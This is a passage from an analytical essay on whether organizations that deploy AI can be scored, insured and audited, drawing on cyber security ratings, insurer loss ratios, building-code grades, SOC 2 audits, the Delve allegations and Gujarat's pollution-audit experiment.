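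Underwriters ask a business who is responsible for AI risk for much the same reason. However, the safety lead in the experiment was an agent, and Srinivasan and colleagues changed the configuration of an AI system without studying any businesses. The result is not evidence that a company with a named head of AI safety has fewer losses, since a person with that title may have no time, authority or access to the agents.

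All four comparisons are between configurations, so they show that a deployer could make the same model considerably safer or more dangerous, but not how much deployers actually differ. If nearly every law firm bought the same contract reader and kept the vendor's settings, the configurations would be almost identical, and the remaining differences would come from the contracts and the people reading the summaries. The size of the differences among Xu and colleagues' simulated customers, and between Firms A and B in the earlier example, depends on numbers that someone chose.

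Harm probably varies more between deployers of agents than between deployers of finished products. A business that builds its own refund agent has to decide what the agent can access, how much it can refund and who approves exceptions. A business that buys a chat assistant has fewer decisions to make, and the vendor may already have made the dangerous ones. A deployer score would then be more informative about the first business than about the second.

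### When the choice of chatbot matters more

Tests of chatbots before the US midterm elections suggest the opposite. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

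Anthropic objected that the testers had partly used Claude's developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the ordinary website. If so, how the testers accessed Claude made little difference, while switching from Claude to ChatGPT cut errors by more than two-thirds. A campaign group choosing a chatbot to answer voters' questions would have learned more from a model score than from an inspection of its own procedures.

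Both routes to Claude are Anthropic's own configurations, so the test didn't compare organizations that use Claude. It also measured the answers before any staff could correct them. A county election office might do much better than the raw figure if it restricted the chatbot to the office's current web pages and had a clerk review the answers each week.

Microsoft has long built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, yet Copilot's error rate was more than twice ChatGPT's. If both were running similar models in October, Microsoft's deployment did worse than OpenAI's, perhaps because of how each searched the web for current voting rules. But both companies switch between models, and it isn't clear from the published rates which ones answered. Microsoft said it has since improved Copilot's election answers, which it might have done by changing the model, the search or the instructions.

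Vendors are best placed to measure these differences directly. Workday could calculate the impact ratio for each employer that uses its screening features, then compare employers filling similar jobs from similar applicant pools. If the ratios varied no more than chance would produce, the software would account for most of the result, and scoring the employers would add little. Wide variation among employers using the same features would make the employers the better thing to examine. A company hosting customer-service agents could likewise compare how often each client's agent issues wrong refunds. No vendor appears to have published such a comparison, and a vendor that is being sued has good reason to avoid publishing one.

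## Whether scores of organizations predict losses

Even if deployers of the same model differ widely in risk, a score helps an insurer only if it can identify the safer ones before losses occur. Testing this means recording the scores and comparing them with later losses. Researchers have done this for cybersecurity ratings, and others have compared grades of local building departments with insurance claims. Nobody appears to have made either kind of comparison for organizations that deploy AI.

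### How a maturity score is built

Companies have used maturity models to manage technology since the 1980s. Most of the early models for AI ethics came from technology companies and consultancies, including Microsoft and Salesforce. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) presents one based on the voluntary AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency.

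Their questionnaire has 60 statements grouped into nine topics. One, for example, is that the company regularly evaluates and documents bias in its AI systems. An assessor rates each relevant statement as low, medium or high on three criteria:

- coverage, or how much of the framework's advice on the subject the company follows
- robustness, or whether trained people do the work regularly, under a company-wide policy and with enough resources
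- input diversity, or how many kinds of people inside and outside the company contribute

A low rating is worth one point, a medium two and a high three. The total determines the score for that statement.

| Total points | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | High on all three |
| 8 | 4 | Two high, one medium |
| 6–7 | 3 | Medium on all three |
| 4–5 | 2 | Two medium, one low |
| 3 | 1 | Low on all three |

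Suppose the online retailer in the earlier example tests its refund agent thoroughly every month but never consults anyone outside the engineering team. It might get two highs and a low, for seven points and a score of 3. A retailer that did everything moderately well would also score 3, though an insurer might much prefer the first.

The score also depends heavily on the assessor. If one assessor rates a company medium on all three criteria and a slightly more generous colleague rates it high, the first gives it a 3 and the second a 5. Dotan and colleagues expect "vast variations" in how assessors use the guidelines. They consider some subjectivity unavoidable, and ask assessors to give evidence for each score so that others can follow the reasoning. That is sensible for a company that wants to find its own weaknesses, but less helpful to an insurer comparing two applicants whose assessors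 had different standards.

Assessors can average the scores within each of the framework's four parts, which cover identifying risks, measuring them, managing them and governing the whole process. These separate averages show when a company does well only on governance, which an overall average would hide. Such a company may have written policies that it doesn't carry out.

Dotan and colleagues chose not to grade results, such as how fair a company's AI is. They argue that fairness depends on context and that companies should be free to decide how to measure it. They acknowledge that a company could therefore score highly and still do harm. They tried out the questionnaire with start-up leaders, investors and AI ethics specialists, which can show whether the questions make sense but not whether the scores predict anything.

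*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger exercise, a survey of executives at 1,000 companies in early 2024. Each company received one score for its policies and management and another for the safeguards it had in full operation. About 9% of companies reached the top level for policies and management, but only 0.8% reached it for safeguards, and none reached it for both. An assessor who read only a company's policies could easily overestimate its safeguards. Several of the researchers work for Accenture, a consultancy that advises companies on AI.

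The survey relied on executives' accounts of their own companies. It also asked only about safeguards against the risks the executives considered relevant, so a company lost no points for a risk it had overlooked. Companies that named more risks tended to score lower on safeguards. Reuel and colleagues suggest that having more risks makes safeguarding against them harder, but the scoring may also have favored companies that had looked less carefully for risks.

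Neither group compared its scores with later incidents, complaints or insurance claims. There is no evidence yet that organizations that score high have fewer losses, although they may well have fewer.

### Security ratings and later incidents

Bitsight sells security ratings of companies. It doesn't use a questionnaire, but looks from outside for signs such as outdated software and infected computers. In 2022 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan tested the ratings against its own clients' records.

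Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* matched Bitsight ratings to 12,000 organizations that had bought cyber insurance through the broker. The study took each organization's rating at the start of a year and counted the attacks it reported to its insurer during that year. The data covered almost 16,000 company-years from 2018 to 2021, with an incident rate of 2.35%, or roughly 375 incidents.

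| Bitsight rating | Likelihood of an incident, compared with the best-rated group |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 |
| 650–700 | 1.5 |
| 500–650 | 3.2 |
| 300–500 | 4.8 |

This is good evidence that an outsider can rank organizations by risk in advance, but the rating is a poor guide to what will happen to any one company. If 2% of the best-rated companies had an incident in a year, 9.6% of the worst-rated would, so more than 90% of the worst-rated would have none. An insurer with thousands of customers could use that difference to set prices, but a bank choosing between two suppliers would learn less from it.

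The overall rating was the fifth-best predictor among the 14 measures that correlated with incidents. The best was how quickly a company fixed known flaws in its software, followed by whether its desktop software was up to date. Bitsight had given the most informative measures too little weight in the overall rating, and planned to use the findings to revise its formula. It would then need to test the new formula on different claims, because a formula adjusted to fit one set of claims will perform well on that set.

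How well a score predicts losses also depends on which losses are counted. Earlier research by Bitsight had linked weak encryption settings to ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. Marsh McLennan found a weaker link when it counted all kinds of attack. A score for AI deployers might likewise predict leaks of private data but not bad advice to customers.

The study measured how often companies reported incidents, not how much the incidents cost. Many reports lead to no insurance payment. The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, counts 28,555 US cyber claims that insurers closed without payment in 2024 and 9,941 that they paid. A company with a low rating might report more incidents without costing its insurer more.

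Company size could explain part of the result. A large company has more computers in which an outsider can find faults, and more for criminals to attack. Marsh McLennan describes comparing the ratings of victims and non-victims directly, with no adjustment for size or industry. On the other hand, every company in the sample had bought insurance. If insurers had already turned away the worst risks, the ratings might separate companies more sharply in the economy as a whole.

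Both companies had an interest in a positive result, since Bitsight sells the ratings and Marsh McLennan sells insurance and advice on cyber risk. However, Marsh McLennan chose the method and didn't give Bitsight access to its claims data. Bitsight (2022) publicized the work as an independent study using data on 365,000 organizations. It supplied ratings for that many, but the comparison covered only 12,000. IHS Markit's *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets* also reports that Bitsight's ratings predict data breaches, but IHS Markit had built a product for investors from the ratings.

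Insurers also see a link between a company's controls and the size of its losses. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) reports that customers' decisions significantly affected the size of the loss in over 80% of large claims, and that good detection and response can cut the cost of a claim by a factor of 1,000. But an investigator who knows how an attack ended can usually find a decision that made it worse, so the 80% figure doesn't show that an underwriter can tell beforehand which applicants will decide well.

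### The best cyber insurers

If insurers can identify safer customers, the insurers that choose most carefully should have lower loss ratios (the share of premiums paid out in claims). Trout and colleagues studied the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in the United States from 2018 to 2024. The best-performing quarter of these groups had loss ratios that averaged 29 percentage points below the market's. Trout and colleagues attribute much of this gap to careful choice of customers, required security controls and advice on preventing losses.

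The comparison picks a new best five insurers each year, after the results are known. Even if all 20 were equally skillful, the five luckiest would be well below the average. A better test is whether the same insurers stay ahead. The table follows the best five of 2023 into the next year, using the 2025 report and NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024).

| Insurer | Loss ratio in 2023 | Loss ratio in 2024 |
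|---|---|---|
| Starr | 0.0% | 96.3% |
| AmTrust | 4.9% | 48.3% |
| Hartford | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| Beazley | 18.3% | 9.2% |
| Intact | 18.6% | Not in the top 20 |
| Simple average of the top 20 | 39.3% | 52.5% |

Starr went from the best of the 20 to the worst, and AmTrust finished close to the average. Starr's zero looks odd for an insurer with $260 million in cyber premiums, and the regulators warn that companies may later correct their figures. Hartford and Beazley stayed ahead, so luck probably doesn't explain everything. Beazley's result fits the explanation given by Trout and colleagues, who name it as an insurer that combines cover with sophisticated help in preventing losses. But the table leaves out policies from offshore insurers. Beazley moved a block of its US business from an offshore company in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium*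 (2026), so its earlier figures cover only part of that business.

Loss ratios also depend on prices. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $50 million in claims has a loss ratio of 50%. If competition forces it to cut prices by 10%, the ratio rises to about 56% with the same customers and the same claims. Insurance Journal reports that US cyber insurance prices fell for eight quarters in a row up to early 2026. The market's loss ratio reached 53% in 2025.

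The type of policy also affects an insurer's loss ratio. Excess policies, which pay only after another policy has reached its limit, brought in 31% of US cyber premiums in 2024 but accounted for about 5% of paid claims. An insurer that sold many of them could have a low loss ratio until a few very large claims arrived.

Trout and colleagues reply that accurate pricing can't explain all of the variation, because the gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during a surge in ransomware. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a surge that doubled every insurer's claims would also double the gap. Two insurers with loss ratios of 20% and 70% would move to 40% and 140% without either becoming more careful relative to the other.

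### Insured companies in Germany

Trout and colleagues also cite figures from Germany, where losses among companies with cyber insurance rose by about 70% over four years, while the economic impact of cybercrime rose by 250%. The figures come from Allianz Commercial, which sells cyber insurance. It attributes the smaller rise to its customers' precautions, many of which insurers require, and to insurers' advice and help after attacks.

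If both started at 100, insured losses would have reached 170 and the wider impact 350. But the two figures measure different things. The first comes from the insurance industry, and the second is an estimate of what cybercrime costs the economy. That estimate can rise because researchers count new kinds of cost, while policy limits can hold down what insurers pay.

Companies that buy insurance may also have had better security to begin with, because insurers reject some applicants and companies careful enough to insure themselves may take other precautions too. Neither the German figures nor the loss ratios separate the effect of scoring from those of price, luck, advice and the kind of company that buys insurance. To isolate the effect of scoring, an insurer could score all its applicants and insure some that fell just short of its usual standard. If those companies had clearly more claims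 than similar companies just above the standard, the score would be helping to predict losses.

### Doubts about cyber insurers

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm by improving security. Their citations include Josephine Wolff's book *Cyberinsurance Policy* and a 2024 study by Adriko and Nurse of insurers' application forms. One reason for doubt is that insurance can encourage crime. A ransomware gang that expects an insurer to pay may attack more companies or demand more money. Car insurance has no close equivalent, because other drivers don't choose whom to hit based on that person's insurance.

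Insurers also bear only part of the damage. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that cyber policies cover 28% of an insured company's losses in the average breach. If better monitoring cost $40,000 a year and prevented $100,000 in expected losses, the company would gain by buying it. An insurer that covered 28% of the losses would save only $28,000, so it wouldn't pay for the company's monitoring. It could make monitoring a condition of cover, but might then lose the customer to a less demanding competitor.

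These doubts are compatible with the Bitsight results, because a score can predict losses without reducing them. A driver's age helps car insurers predict accidents, even though drivers can't change their age to get a lower premium. A deployer score could also be useful for pricing even if no deployer improved its controls to get a better score, but regulators would then have less reason to want one.

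### Building codes and hail

American property insurers use grades of local governments that resemble deployer scores. The Insurance Services Office, whose fire schedule appeared earlier, also grades how strict a community's building code is and how well local officials enforce it. It grades the organization that oversees construction without inspecting every house. The program draws on more than 1,200 data points, according to Trout and colleagues. It covers over 20,000 communities, and about 87% of Americans live in a graded area, according to MTAS's *What is the Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule?*, a guide for local governments in Tennessee.

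In *Convective Storm Vulnerability* (2013), Czajkowski and Simmons tested whether the grades track hail losses. They chose Missouri, where hail is frequent and each municipality adopts and enforces its own building code. Their main data covered about a fifth of the state's property insurance market from 2008 to 2010 and included 12,329 hail claims worth $94.4 million. After accounting for differences in the storms and the property exposed to them, they found that damage was about 10% to 20% lower where codes were effective and well enforced. The pattern held for hailstones of every size, according to the Wharton Risk Center's short summary of the study, *Quantifying the Role of Effective and Well-Enforced Building Codes* (2013).

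A plausible explanation is that hail does more damage to a roof with several layers of shingles, and building codes, when enforced, generally make roofers remove the old layers before adding a new one. Codes are designed mainly for other hazards, such as wind and earthquakes, so the grades seem to reflect something general about how well a community builds. This is encouraging for the idea that one deployer score could cover several kinds of AI failure. But well-run towns may also have other advantages that the researchers couldn't fully measure, such as homeowners who look after their roofs.

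The Insurance Services Office, which issues the grades, and the insurer Travelers supplied data and research support for the study. Verisk, the parent company of the Insurance Services Office, cites the result in promoting the grades. An independent test in another state would make the finding more convincing.

A home's roof may be more informative than its town's grade, so an insurer that could check either would probably start with the roof. Czajkowski and Simmons cite insurance-industry research in Texas in which homes with impact-resistant asphalt shingles were 40% to 60% less likely to have a claim. This isn't directly comparable with the Missouri result, which concerns the amount of damage. An underwriter might similarly learn more from an AI agent's permissions than from a general grade for the company, and use the grade when it can't inspect every agent.

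The hazard also matters a great deal. In the United States between 1996 and 2011, hailstones of about 2.5 to 3 inches caused almost half of all hail damage but fell in just over 3% of hailstorms. Excellent building inspectors can't make a town in the path of such storms as cheap to insure as one that rarely gets hail. Similarly, good checking alone couldn't make Firm B as safe as Firm A.

There is less evidence for the fire schedule, for which Trout and colleagues give no loss data. They write that insurers offer discounts because the fire and building-code schedules work, and cite a finding that adopting up-to-date building codes saves $11 for every $1 spent. That finding is about the codes themselves and doesn't show whether a community's grade predicts its losses. Insurers' long use of the fire schedule suggests that they find it useful, though some may use it because their competitors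 do.

### Testing a score for AI deployers

The most promising lesson from cybersecurity is to score companies on their observed behavior rather than their own descriptions of it. Bitsight's best predictor was how quickly a company made repairs, which an outsider can observe. An assessor could measure some of the AI controls described earlier in the same way, such as how quickly a deployer installs fixes. Insurers could then use claims to weight each measure, since experts' first guesses at the weights may be as far off as Bitsight's were.

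Testing whether scores predict losses would take a lot of companies. Suppose an insurer split its customers into a better-scoring half and a worse-scoring half, and the worse half was twice as likely to have a claim. If claims were as common as incidents in the Marsh McLennan study, 200 customers would produce about five claims a year, perhaps three in one half and two in the other, which the insurer couldn't distinguish from chance. By a standard statistical calculation, it would need about 3,000 customers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year.

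An insurer could instead follow 600 customers for five years, but their AI systems would change in the meantime. Even in the worst hail areas, roofs often last seven to ten years, so three years of claims can still reflect the houses an insurer covers today. Trout and colleagues cite research in which the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow eightfold in the year between scoring a company and counting its claims. Claims from two years ago might involve agents that nobody uses anymore.

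A deployer's score might stay useful for longer than a score for a model or an AI system. A company that fixes faults promptly and listens to its reviewers may keep those habits when it replaces its agents. If so, old claims would still be useful for assessing the company after its software had changed. This is one of the better arguments for scoring deployers, but it needs testing, because a company might be careful with a chatbot it has run for years and careless with a new agent it is rushing to launch.

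Insurers have sometimes judged risks well with very little data. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious accident about once every 400 years of reactor operation. A later study found this roughly right, while a government estimate of once every 20,000 years was far too low. But the insurers were estimating the risk for the whole industry. To predict which plants were most dangerous, they would also have needed to rank the operators correctly.

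Pooling records would help with the shortage of claims. In the United States, malpractice insurers and anesthesiologists have combined confidential claims for decades to learn which practices harm patients. Deaths from anesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment and drugs may have contributed. AI insurers could pool their claims in the same way and record each customer's score when the policy began.

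Insurers could also study events that are more common than claims. If a fifth of companies had a serious near miss each year, an insurer would need only about 275 customers, instead of 3,000, to detect the same twofold difference in risk. But careful companies look harder for near misses and so report more of them, which could make companies with good scores look riskier than those with bad scores. Outside reviewers would therefore have to count the near misses in a random sample of each company's logs.

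## Whether supplier audits and certificates can be trusted

A company that hires a supplier rarely has claims data on it, so it has to judge from documents how safely the supplier uses AI. Suppose the online retailer in the earlier example replaces its own refund agent with one run by a customer-support company. The support company becomes a deployer, but the retailer still loses money or customers when the agent makes a mistake. Before signing, the retailer can send a questionnaire, negotiate contract terms, and ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

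### Four ways to check a supplier

| Check | Who does the checking | Who usually pays | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The buyer, from the supplier's own answers | Each side, in staff time | Policies, responsible staff, past incidents | Whether the answers are true |
| Contract terms | The buyer's lawyers, and later its inspectors if the contract allows them in | Each side | What the supplier promises and what it owes if it breaks a promise | Whether the agent works, unless the terms require tests |
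| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm | The supplier | Controls over customers' data | Whether the agent's decisions are right |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The supplier | How the organization manages AI | How often any particular system fails |

The questionnaire is cheap, and the retailer can ask about whatever worries it most, such as how often the support company's staff overrule the agent. But the supplier fills it in and, like someone applying for insurance, has a reason to understate its risk.

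A contract can make those answers binding. The retailer could require a $500 limit on refunds, notice before the supplier changes the model, and a monthly sample of traces. These terms would give the retailer regular evidence of what the agent does, which the other three checks usually don't. A small retailer may not have the bargaining power to get such terms.

For a SOC 2 report, a certified public accountant examines whether a supplier's controls over customer data are well designed and working. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that the report can cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (whether a system processes data correctly). Processing integrity comes closest to the agent's behavior, but a supplier can leave it out. A typical report might show that only three managers can change the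 agent's settings, but it wouldn't show that the agent refunds the wrong customer once in every 1,000 requests.

Auditors for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate look at policies, assigned responsibilities and risk assessments, among other things. Kim and colleagues group the standard with guidance meant mainly for organizations' internal use.

The retailer can fill some of the gap itself. It could test the agent on 1,000 of last year's refund requests, for which it already knows the right answers, and count the mistakes. Few buyers could do this for every supplier, so most will rely on somebody else's report.

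### A review of both the system and the people

In Kim and colleagues' assurance prototype, the assessor first finds out who fills each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and the people the system affects. A responsibility matrix sets out how involved each role should be at every stage of the system's life, and the assessor uses it to decide whom to interview about what. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents.

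The assessor then fills in the maturity matrix described earlier, with grades from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Most practices get one grade for the process and another for the result. For example, a team might get a good process grade for agreeing with managers on how a tool would fit into existing work, but a poor result grade because the tool didn't fit. The whole system gets one of four overall ratings. One of these is only for cases where the assessor didn't have enough access, so a supplier couldn't earn a good rating by withholding its records.

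In the first trial, the researchers interviewed four people about the document-tagging tool, which the company had already retired. One said the project came from the business's "aggressiveness" to show it was doing something with AI, and there had been little evidence that the tool was feasible. Another said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The second trial involved seven people working on the housing tool, which was still in testing. Three successive teams had developed it, and one of its users had found no way to get concrete information about its effects.

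A SOC 2 report would probably have missed all of this. But the researchers didn't collect data, performance results or documents from either system, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the grading of results. They also used the first set of interviews to write the maturity matrix, so its good fit with that case is less impressive. PwC, an accounting firm that could sell such reviews, helped pay for the research.

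The method may have trouble attracting customers. One of the six experts couldn't "fathom" any organization they had worked for submitting to it. Three experts also suggested changes for companies that use someone else's model, such as adding a role for "integrators", and the support company would need a version with those changes.

### The Delve allegations

Suppliers want SOC 2 reports quickly because customers won't sign contracts without them. Dozens of software vendors now help companies prepare for the examination, and some promise results within weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors can't issue the report because they aren't accounting firms, so some refer clients to a network of small firms that can. Terry O'Brien of the auditing firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy in February 2026 that any five reports from such a source could be identical except for the client's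 logo. O'Brien has an interest in criticizing these firms because Schellman competes with them.

The next month, an anonymous client of Delve, one of these vendors, made much more serious claims. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company wrote auditors' conclusions before any independent review and gave clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. According to the post, more than 99% of clients over six months went through the same two audit firms. DeepDelver also says that Delve gave their employer a public page listing its security measures before any of the work was done, and that the employer used the page to close deals.

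Delve's founders deny the allegations. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) quotes them calling the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and selective screenshots. The company blamed the similarities between reports on standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Delve also said it had never signed an audit report and compared itself to tax software. In April the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. A timeline from Infinity Compliance records that one founder then apologized for operational gaps during rapid growth and offered customers free repeat audits and a new network of auditors.

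The case concerns data security, and a buyer can't tell from one anonymous account how much of it is true. But accountants were already worried about the business arrangement behind it. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns that auditors' independence is at risk if one vendor refers most of their clients, sets their deadlines or sells the examination in a package at a price the vendor controls. An auditor of AI systems could easily end up in the same position. If a report turns out to be worthless, the companies that relied on it may face the legal consequences, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

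The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) has other accountants review the work of audit firms in its program every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). But a new firm can sell reports for some time before its first review, according to Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*. In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 engagement is often not enough, and that they should compare several, often about five, when they see warning signs. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across them, the work doesn't meet professional standards, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

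Comparing five of a firm's reports should expose a firm that signs the same report for everybody, but it would rarely catch one that occasionally signs a false report as a favor. If 1% of a firm's reports were false, a random sample of five would include a false one only about 5% of the time.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether auditors tell the truth about the companies that pay them comes from factories in India. In 1996 the state of Gujarat began requiring certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports.

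In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the state's two largest cities to the new arrangement for two years.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
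| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | None that affected the auditor | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Audits that falsely reported a plant as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

A full audit cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), so many auditors in the existing system probably weren't taking all the measurements. According to a summary of the experiment, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than implausibly low ones.

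Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old system was the main cause of the false reporting, and that the new one hadn't simply attracted more honest auditors.

The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an accurate report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had temporarily cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of plants as a penalty. Truthful audits might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had lacked such powers.

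Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue each depends on the others. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would attract business even with some checking.

Pollution is also easier to recheck than an AI agent. A second team returned to the same plant, typically about 10 days later, and measured the same pollutants in the same way. By the time someone rechecked the support company's agent, it might be running on a new model. To make a recheck possible, the auditor could save the version it tested, or the second team could examine records from the original period, such as refunds that staff later reversed.

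### What makes auditors find more

In Gujarat, plants both chose and paid their auditors. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, separates these two influences a little better. It analyzes 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, comparing audits of the same factory over time. One large auditing company carried out all the audits, mostly at factories chosen by the brands that bought the goods.

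| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| At least one auditor had visited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all female, instead of all male | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all male | 7% more |
| The best-trained auditor had taken seven more courses | About one more, where the average audit found 6.5 |

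More experienced auditors also found more violations, though each extra year of experience added less. A graduate degree made no clear difference, and neither did arriving unannounced.

The effect of who paid is much smaller than the distortion in Gujarat. This may be because factories usually couldn't choose a lenient auditor, even when they paid for the audit. But the two settings differ in many other ways, and Short and colleagues' study didn't randomly assign who paid or which auditors did the work. It also had no measure of the true number of violations, so Short and colleagues infer that audits finding more violations were better.

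The study suggests that buyers of AI services should ask who will be on the audit team. The managers Short and colleagues interviewed chose auditing companies carefully, but mostly let those companies choose the individual auditors. In the factory audits, specific training mattered more than a degree. Similarly, an auditor who had learned to read an AI agent's traces might find faults that a more senior colleague would miss.

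Credit rating agencies have a similar problem, despite having far more resources. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at an agency that rated bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies themselves. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

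The second study's method would be useful for AI. If one assessor worked for deployers and another for their customers, researchers could compare the two assessors' scores for the same deployers. A larger gap for the first assessor's biggest clients would be a warning, even before any of those clients had a loss.

### When honest raters disagree

Assessors would still disagree if conflicts of interest were removed. Several agencies often rate the same company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) record for investors. The average correlation between five agencies' ratings was 0.61, according to MIT Sloan, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Credit ratings agree far more closely, but that doesn't prove they're accurate, since all the agencies can be too generous.

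*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2019) broke the agencies' disagreement down into three parts. Measurement (how they judged the same quality) accounted for 56%, scope (which qualities they considered) for 38%, and the weight they gave each quality for 6%.

Two assessors of the support company could disagree in the same ways. One might judge human review by reading the policy, and the other by counting how often staff reverse a refund. Only one might include the company's defenses against hidden instructions. If AI ratings resembled ESG ratings, a committee that standardized only the weights would remove very little of the disagreement. It would do better to specify what evidence assessors must use, such as by requiring each of them to recheck 200 randomly chosen refunds.

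Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced its judgment of particular qualities. An assessor impressed by a supplier's security team might therefore grade its refund agent too generously. To avoid this, different people could grade the two without seeing each other's results.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) find that the ratings contain some signal, especially in their relationship with stock returns. But they oppose standardizing the ratings, because this would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate. A deployer that knew an assessor would always check 200 refunds might review refunds carefully and neglect everything else the agent did. Assessors might avoid some of this by adding a few unannounced tests to a standard core set, and buyers could still compare the core results.

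### Assigning auditors and sharing the cost

The Gujarat reforms could work for AI suppliers if enough buyers acted together. A group of retailers might require every support company to pay into a pool, which an independent office would use to hire auditors and assign them at random. If an audit cost $20,000, rechecking one in five at the same price would add an average of $4,000 per audit. That would be a modest increase for a supplier with large customers but harder for a start-up to afford.

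Random rechecks also deter auditors better than an occasional review by colleagues. If an auditor filed 10 false reports in a year and each had a 20% chance of being rechecked by the office, the chance that at least one would be rechecked is about 89%. The second team would still have to recognize that the report was false.

The main obstacle is that companies can refuse to join the pool. Gujarat required its plants to have audits, but a support company could stay out and offer customers a cheaper report instead. Some customers might accept it because they only need a document for their files. The arrangement would probably need a law, or backing from buyers and insurers large enough to turn away suppliers that refuse to join.

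Governments have been reluctant to change how auditors get their work. When Duflo and colleagues published their experiment, they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory auditor rotation, but Congress didn't adopt it. In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit-rating agencies to agree to be paid in advance. This makes the fee depend less on the result, but the company still chooses the agency. Gujarat itself adopted the reformed system in January 2015.

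### Licensed verifiers and insurers

Some American lawmakers want governments to license private organizations to check AI companies. Under these proposals, the state would set a level of safety, and independent verification organizations would compete to certify that companies meet it. Supporters argue that these organizations would know more about AI than legislators do and could update their standards faster. Ball, who also favors regulating leading developers as companies, compares the idea to bank supervision.

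In AI Frontiers, the law professor Gabriel Weil reviews the main proposals. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers. Connecticut passed a law creating a pilot program with up to five approved organizations, whose certificates would help companies in court but not protect them completely. California's SB 813, which failed, would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits. Virginia is studying the idea.

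Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifier, which raises much the same concern as AIUC's several roles. Competition for repeat business could make verifiers even more lenient. Supporters of licensing reply that the government could revoke a lenient verifier's license. Weil answers that officials would need enough expertise to challenge the verifier's technical judgments, in which case there would be less reason to hire verifiers.

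That answer is too pessimistic about cheap checks. Gujarat's regulator could have a second team repeat the measurements, so it didn't need to judge each plant's engineering. A state could likewise assign licensed verifiers at random, pay them from a pool and have other verifiers repeat a sample of their tests. The companies being checked would then no longer choose their verifiers or pay them directly, which are the arrangements Weil objects to. This would work best for tests with clear results, such as whether an agent exceeds a spending limit. Two competent verifiers might honestly disagree about whether a developer's plans for a dangerous model are adequate, and a regulator would need its own experts to decide who was right.

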